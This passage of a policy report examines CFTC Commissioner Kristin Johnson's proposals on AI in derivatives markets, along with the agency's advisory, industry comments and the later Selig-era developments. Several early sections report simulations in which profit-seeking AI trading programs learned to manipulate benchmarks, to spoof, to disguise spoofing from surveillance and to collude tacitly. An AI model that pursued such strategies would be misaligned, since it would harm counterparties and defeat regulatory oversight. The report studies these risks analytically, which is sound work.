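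This is a good answer for registered firms and for those that ignore warnings, but it is less convincing for an unregistered trading firm that was careless without being reckless. There does seem to be a gap, then, though it is narrower than a general failure of manipulation law. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023 would have closed a similar gap in securities law, but it would not have changed derivatives law. According to Rauterberg, the bill would have made people liable for violations by the AI they deploy, without proof of intent, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent those violations.

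### Do programs really learn this?

Rauterberg, Wellman and their colleagues built a simulated exchange and gave a learning program a contract whose value depended on a benchmark, the average trade price weighted by volume. They rewarded the program only for profit. It learned to trade heavily at a loss to move the benchmark, and earned more on the contract than it lost on the trades. In a wheat market, for example, a trader might lose $10,000 pushing the benchmark up by ten cents a bushel but gain $50,000 on a contract for 500,000 bushels. The researchers got this result with two learning methods, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of one algorithm.

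*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a trading program whose only goal was profit learned to spoof, as long as it could place and cancel limit orders. This is close to Johnson's hypothetical. It also suggests that restricting how freely a learning program can cancel orders could be a practical safeguard.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a program that had to finish with no position. In their simulated market, a trade of size v permanently moved the price by θ × v^δ, up for a purchase and down for a sale, with δ set at 0.1. Buying ten contracts one at a time would raise the price by 10θ, while selling all ten at once would lower it by only about 1.26θ. A trader could profit by buying slowly and selling quickly if trading costs were low enough.

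The program found profitable strategies of this kind from limited data when prices were moderately volatile. It did better than a rival method that was given the correct form of the market but had to estimate its parameters. The rival did better when volatility was low, and neither worked when it was high. The experiment is good evidence that a program can find a loophole. But the researchers had built a market in which manipulation was the only way to make an expected profit, so the results are weak evidence that a program would manipulate a market where it could also make money honestly.

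Several programs might also learn to compete less with each other. Earlier work by Dou and colleagues (2025) reported apparent collusion among trading algorithms, and Tran and Yu tested whether anything enforced it. In their simulated market, traders who know an asset's true value earn more as a group if they all trade less aggressively, but each has an incentive to trade more. Traders that learned by trial and error scored 0.86 on a scale from 0 (full competition) to 1 (a cartel).

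The researchers then copied the market and made one trader in the copy deviate. In a real cartel, the others would retaliate, but here the rival did not react, and the trader that deviated gained 23% of one period's normal competitive profit. The traders had avoided aggressive orders because random price movements during training made those orders look worse than they were. In a separate pricing game, the same kind of program did retaliate, cutting its price by 1.3 times as much as the cheater had. Of nine language models that played the pricing game without special training, only one retaliated.

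So a market can look like a cartel even if nobody has agreed to anything and no program punishes cheating. Regulators would struggle to call that a conspiracy, though the programs' counterparties could still lose money. Tran and Yu trained very small language models, and much stronger models might behave differently.

All of this evidence comes from simulations whose designers chose how prices respond to trades. It shows that Johnson's example of a model learning to spoof is technically realistic, but not how often such behaviour occurs in live markets.

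### Finding it in the data

The three kinds of data that Johnson described in her Cohen Lecture would help with different parts of the problem. End-of-day positions would have revealed little about Sarao, who normally held no contracts overnight, and would miss a program that bought and sold within a day. Records of executed trades would show what a spoofer bought, but not the orders it cancelled, which appear only in the order messages. To detect benchmark manipulation, investigators would have to connect loss-making trades with a contract that the trader held elsewhere. Rauterberg and his colleagues found that the other traders in the market gained from the manipulator's losses, so investigators might get few complaints.

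These data can reveal a suspicious pattern but may not explain it. Sarao's emails provided the explanation in his case, but a learning program might leave nothing similar. The best substitutes would be the firm's records of the goal it set for the program, the tests it ran, the alerts its staff received, and how they responded. If firms wrote down the kind of understanding Johnson wanted, those records could help prove recklessness or clear a careful firm.

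Johnson also wanted to use AI to catch misconduct. In *The Future Of Finance*, a speech to a compliance conference in London, Johnson (2025) pointed out that exchanges must already run automated systems that can detect possible trading violations. She thought AI could make detection faster and cheaper, and cited tools that search emails, calls and chats for suspicious conversations. The next month she said machine learning had dramatically reduced false alarms in checks for money laundering. She gave no comparable evidence for manipulation in futures markets, where a system might wrongly flag an honest trader who changed their mind.

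Training such a tool is difficult because nobody has a complete list of past manipulation. In the Cohen Lecture, Johnson noted that the SEC had faced the possibility of training its AI on data that reflected the judgments of former employees. A tool that learns from known cases may also miss strategies that no human has tried. *The Agentic Regulator* describes a simulation in which a model learned to disguise spoofing as legitimate market making. Human manipulators will have better tools too. In WatersTechnology's *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*, Wellman said that "supercharged manipulation is likely".

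Johnson described a system in which algorithms narrow down the suspects and human staff investigate them. This makes an unexplainable surveillance model easier to accept, because its alerts only have to be worth investigating. Before an exchange fines a member, though, its staff should be able to give reasons that the member can challenge.

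## Are the CFTC's existing rules enough, and what did Johnson want added?

Johnson thought the CFTC's rules already covered AI but would probably need additions. A clearinghouse that sets margin with a neural network has the same duty to manage risk as one that uses a simple formula. In *Opening Remarks of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson at FIA L&C Panel*, Johnson (2024) told the futures industry in April that AI models "are already subject to regulation". She said the agency had to make sure its rules were "fit for purpose", and she expected it to combine existing rules with new ones "tailored to these new technologies".

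### What the existing rules require

The CFTC's staff acted only on the first half of this position. In the Staff Advisory of 5 December 2024, the CFTC (2024) reminded registered firms of duties they already had. It gave these examples:

| Type of firm | Possible use of AI | Duty that still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Predicting orders in order to allocate computing power | Keep the market open, competitive and efficient |
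| Exchange | Detecting abusive trading | Keep enough compliance staff and resources to review records and monitor trading in real time |
| Exchange | Any automated system | Maintain controls in seven areas, including information security and disaster recovery |
| Clearinghouse | Detecting cyber intrusions or updating code | Keep systems secure and reliable, and manage risk |
| Clearinghouse | Reviewing members' compliance | Apply the rules on membership and monitor credit exposure to members |
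| Clearinghouse | Checking data before settlement | Settle on time and limit exposure to settlement banks |
| Swap dealer | Calculating and collecting margin on uncleared swaps | Confirm that the system performs adequately |
| Fund operator | Writing disclosure documents or account statements | Meet the usual disclosure rules |
| Broker | Accounting for customers' funds | Keep those funds separate from its own |

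Two other reminders may matter more in practice. A clearinghouse stays responsible for work it outsources, even if a supplier's model is faulty. Exchanges and clearinghouses must also tell CFTC staff in advance about material changes to their automated systems, which could help the agency learn about important AI projects early.

The Advisory is not binding and represents only the views of four staff divisions. It also leaves out much of what worried Johnson. It has no heading on firms' own trading programs and does not discuss explainability, correlated trading or concentration among suppliers.

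Behnam (2024), in *Statement of Chairman Rostin Behnam on the Staff Advisory*, called the Advisory "a measured first step". Johnson (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Future-Proofing Financial Markets*, also welcomed it but listed further steps she thought the Commission could take immediately. She said the Advisory warned firms against "AI washing", or exaggerating their use of AI, but it contains no such warning, only a footnote about a separate notice to customers on AI scams.

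### What the industry wanted

The Request for Comment asked 20 questions and drew 26 responses, according to K&L Gates' *CFTC Staff Takes a Measured First Step in Artificial Intelligence*. In a joint response, the Futures Industry Association and two of the largest exchange operators urged the CFTC to regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself (FIA, CME Group and ICE, 2024). For example, they said the agency should ask whether its record-keeping rules still work when a firm uses AI to transcribe phone calls.

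The three organisations gave two practical reasons against a general rule on AI. It would need a definition of AI, and they thought it would be extremely hard to write one that separated AI from other software. Rules that name a technology also go out of date. The CFTC's record-keeping rules mentioned microfiche until 2017, long after firms had stopped using it. The organisations also wanted each firm to decide whether it needed a senior officer for AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) likewise stressed that regulated firms had used AI in various forms for decades.

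Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wanted much more. It asked for explicit standards, compulsory testing before launch and continued monitoring afterwards (Better Markets, 2024). It argued that disclosing risks does not protect investors well when the subject is highly technical. It also supported the definition of AI in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans.

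That definition somewhat helps the industry's case, because a rule that used it could cover almost every trading program in the market. Even the crude selling program in the Flash Crash arguably made decisions towards an objective set by humans.

The other commissioners emphasized different things. The joint letter cited speeches by two Republicans, Summer Mersinger and Caroline Pham, in support of technology-neutral regulation, though both speeches predated the Request. Christy Goldsmith Romero, a Democrat, sponsored the Technology Advisory Committee, whose subcommittee published a report on responsible AI in May 2024. According to *Use of Artificial Intelligence in CFTC-Regulated Markets* (Gilman, 2025), Behnam and Johnson both issued statements supporting the Advisory when it came out. The Commission adopted none of Johnson's additions while she was there.

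### The earlier attempt to regulate algorithms

The joint letter cited the CFTC's own experience with Regulation Automated Trading, which the agency proposed in December 2015 and revised a year later, as a warning. The proposal would have required some firms that traded their own money by algorithm to register with the CFTC. It would also have required firms to test their programs and put limits on their orders. Trading firms fought hard against a provision in the first version that would have let officials inspect their source code without a subpoena.

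The CFTC withdrew the proposal in July 2020. That December it instead adopted a short set of principles requiring exchanges to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions caused by electronic trading. According to the joint letter, the agency had spent considerable resources trying to define automated trading before it gave up. This is true, but it leaves out the dispute over source code, which also badly hurt the proposal, and the new majority that had taken over the Commission.

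The episode partly supports Johnson, because the principles that replaced the rule cover electronic trading in general, and she too wanted a framework for trading technology "regardless of form". But the withdrawal also lost the registration requirement, which would have brought more trading firms under the duty to supervise.

### A survey of firms' AI

Johnson's most modest proposal was to ask about AI in the CFTC's annual systems examinations. The MRAC work plan, which Johnson (2024) presented on 9 April in *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson*, described a survey with the same aim. It would show which registrants used which types of AI and how they controlled the risks. The plan left open whether firms would have to answer.

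The industry's joint letter encouraged the CFTC to keep gathering information but described firms' uses of AI as commercially sensitive. Gathering the information through examinations would partly address that concern, because officials already handle confidential information in them. A voluntary survey might miss the firms with the most to hide, and even a compulsory survey of registrants would miss unregistered traders.

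The questions would also need to be specific, because asking firms only whether they use AI would reveal little about correlated trading or reliance on the same suppliers. The CFTC would need to know who supplies each important model, which version the firm runs and whether the model can place orders. If 15 of 20 brokers named the same margin model, for instance, officials could ask all 15 what they would do if it failed.

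### Six principles

Johnson proposed a framework with six headings: intelligibility, risk, compliance, oversight, market responsibility, and notice and explainability. In *Speech of Commissioner Kristin Johnson*, Johnson (2024) called it "the beginning of an outline" and wrote most of it as questions. Two months later she gave a partly different list that included data quality, bias and testing, and that she drew largely from other regulators' reports.

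The approach resembles how the CFTC already regulates exchanges and clearinghouses. In *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson*, delivered to the Technology Advisory Committee on 2 May, Johnson (2024) explained that these bodies must follow core principles but generally have reasonable discretion over how to do so. Principles last longer than detailed rules, but firms may find it harder to tell whether they have complied. For example, Johnson's outline does not settle whether a broker's staff could claim to understand the outputs of a licensed model if its supplier refused to describe the training data.

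The MRAC plan came closer to actual rules. Its questions included whether firms should have to explain the key features and risks of their models, including purchased models, whether they should do extra testing, and whether they should designate staff to oversee AI. The subcommittee also planned to consider a materiality standard, which could let a firm document its transcription software less carefully than its margin model.

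Johnson and the industry made different proposals, but both favoured principles and technology-neutral rules. In May, she quoted the joint letter's advice to focus on particular uses. They mainly disagreed about whether the existing principles were enough.

### Heavier penalties for using AI

Johnson wanted heavier civil penalties for people who intentionally use AI to commit fraud, manipulate markets or evade CFTC rules. In May 2024 she argued that existing law allowed this. The Commodity Exchange Act ties penalties to the gravity of an offence, and AI can increase an offence's scope, sophistication or potential damage. She also pointed out that the Justice Department planned to seek stiffer sentences where the misuse of AI made a crime significantly more dangerous.

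A penalty for using a particular tool is hard to reconcile with technology-neutral rules. Suppose two fraudsters each steal $1 million from 100 customers, one with cloned voices and the other by making ordinary phone calls. Under neutral rules they would face the same penalty, and adding to it because one used AI would be unfair. If voice cloning helped the first fraudster rob 10,000 customers, an extra penalty for AI would be unnecessary, because the CFTC could already ask for more based on the greater harm.

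Deterrence is a better argument for Johnson's higher penalties, because she also said that AI could make fraud harder to detect. If a fraudster expects to gain $1 million and the CFTC catches half of such frauds, the total payment has to exceed $2 million to make the fraud unprofitable on average. If AI means the CFTC catches only one in five, the payment has to exceed $5 million. But the agency could raise penalties for any method that makes misconduct harder to find, without mentioning AI.

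A penalty for using AI would also not cover some of the cases that concerned her. The trading bot in her South African example did not exist, and in another case she cited in December 2024, the CFTC had alleged that the defendants misrepresented their use of AI. Because she wanted to punish only intentional misuse, the penalty would not apply to a firm whose program learned to manipulate prices without anyone intending it.

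Guidance that treats AI as an aggravating factor when it increases harm or helps conceal misconduct would avoid most of these problems. Johnson argued for something close to this in May, but by December she wanted "a formal policy of enhancing penalties" for people who use AI to lure investors into fraud.

### Two task forces

Johnson also proposed a task force of eight financial regulators: the CFTC, the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the federal agencies responsible for national banks, deposit insurance, credit unions, housing finance and consumer finance. She worried about conflicting rules because many CFTC registrants belong to large banking groups or answer to more than one regulator. The task force would have shared information and advised the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

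All eight agencies already sit on the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, so a new group might have duplicated its work. But Johnson's experience of the swaps reforms suggests that a new group could still have been useful. She recalled that CFTC and SEC staff had held joint roundtables with firms, academics and public interest groups, which allowed them to study an unfamiliar market in depth. A council responsible for the whole financial system would have less time for such study.

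The other task force, within the CFTC, would have worked on AI fraud. Its members could have developed expertise in cloned voices and fake trading bots. But the enforcement division already had a task force for cybersecurity and emerging technologies, created in June 2023. A new team would not by itself provide more investigators. Johnson seems to have recognised this, since she also asked for more resources.

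### The operational resilience rule

The CFTC came closer to a binding rule on suppliers when it proposed in December 2023 that brokers and swap dealers maintain programmes for information security, relationships with outside suppliers, and recovery from disruptions. The proposal followed the attack on ION that January and applied whether or not a supplier used AI. Johnson stressed the need to cover suppliers of critical services, and in April 2024 she said that oversight of models should be equally comprehensive.

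This rule would probably have done more about shared suppliers than any of her five AI proposals, because it would have given firms duties that the CFTC could enforce. But it would have regulated only the suppliers' customers, so a cloud company could still have refused to cooperate with a small broker. The Commission had not adopted it when Johnson left in September 2025.

### What happened to her proposals

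Johnson's agenda lost much of its political support in January 2025. The CFTC (2024) had presented the Request for Comment as complementing the Biden administration's directives on AI, and the Advisory took its definition of AI from Biden's executive order. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January. The duties in the Advisory remained in force because they come from the Commodity Exchange Act and the CFTC's own rules.

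In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission. Johnson had designed her proposal around the institute as a partner, though the eight regulators could have cooperated without it. At Brookings that September, she still wanted regulators to share more information.

Her proposal for a fraud task force was also unsuccessful. She repeated it in Chicago on 24 January 2025. Eleven days later Pham, by then acting chairman, reorganised the enforcement division's task forces into two, neither of which specialised in AI. One covered complex fraud, and the other covered retail fraud and general enforcement.

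The MRAC work plan had a small influence. The Advisory lists the committee's materials among its sources, and staff wrote that they might discuss AI during examinations, which is much weaker than asking every firm a standard set of questions. Johnson was still asking for better information on the day the Advisory came out. There is no public sign that the CFTC has since carried out her survey, adopted her six principles or introduced a formal penalty policy for AI.

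### The CFTC under Michael Selig

Michael Selig, who became CFTC chairman in December 2025, told Congress that he had promised to "roll back outdated rules and regulations" (Selig, 2026, *Testimony Of CFTC Chairman Michael S. Selig*). According to Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig Unveils the Agency's Comprehensive Regulatory Agenda*, he also favours principles-based regulation and closer alignment with the SEC. Johnson wanted both too, but she expected them to lead to some new rules on AI.

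In May 2026, Selig said the CFTC might regulate how exchanges and other regulated entities use AI (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*). Risk.net ran a firmer headline, *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. The CFTC does not seem to have proposed such a rule by early December. Selig is the only commissioner, so he could adopt one without a colleague's vote, and nobody on the Commission could publish a dissent.

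So far the CFTC has mostly held discussions. In March 2026 it set up an Innovation Task Force, which covers AI, crypto assets and prediction markets. A separate Innovation Advisory Committee discussed the same three subjects on 20 August, according to Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026). In September the CFTC (2026) announced a series of public forums, starting on 28 October with one on "artificial intelligence and agentic finance".

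EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) described an agenda of two sessions. The first was on how what the CFTC calls "Super Intelligence" could change trading, price discovery, risk management and oversight. The second was on agents that carry out transactions for market participants, including which CFTC requirements might apply to them. The agenda continued a discussion that Johnson had helped to start by asking, in 2024, what would stop a learning program from breaking the rules. It included no decisions, and the panellists EconoTimes listed came mostly from companies, with no academics or consumer groups.

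Selig promised a "grounded" approach to AI agents that would take account of their risks, and asked the industry for advice, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. At a CFTC session covered by John Lothian News, industry participants suggested replacing some manual audits with formal verification, which proves mathematically that code meets a specification. Formal verification could show that an agent will never place an order above a set size. Proving that an agent will never manipulate a market would be much harder, because someone would first have to define manipulation precisely enough for a proof.

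The CFTC also has fewer people to supervise these systems. Selig told Congress in April 2026 that the agency had lost about 20% of its workforce and was using AI and automation to compensate, according to *CFTC Turns to AI as Staff Shrinks, Commodities Trading Evolves* (2026). If it started with a little over 700 staff, fewer than 600 would remain. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* reports that he also wants AI to help with surveillance, as Johnson did.

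John Lothian News described the session as part of a wider effort by the administration to end "regulation by enforcement", in which agencies set policy through individual cases. If the CFTC brings fewer cases, firms will have fewer court decisions and settlements from which to learn how old duties apply to AI. It then becomes more important for the agency to explain those duties in advance, in more detail than it did in the Advisory.
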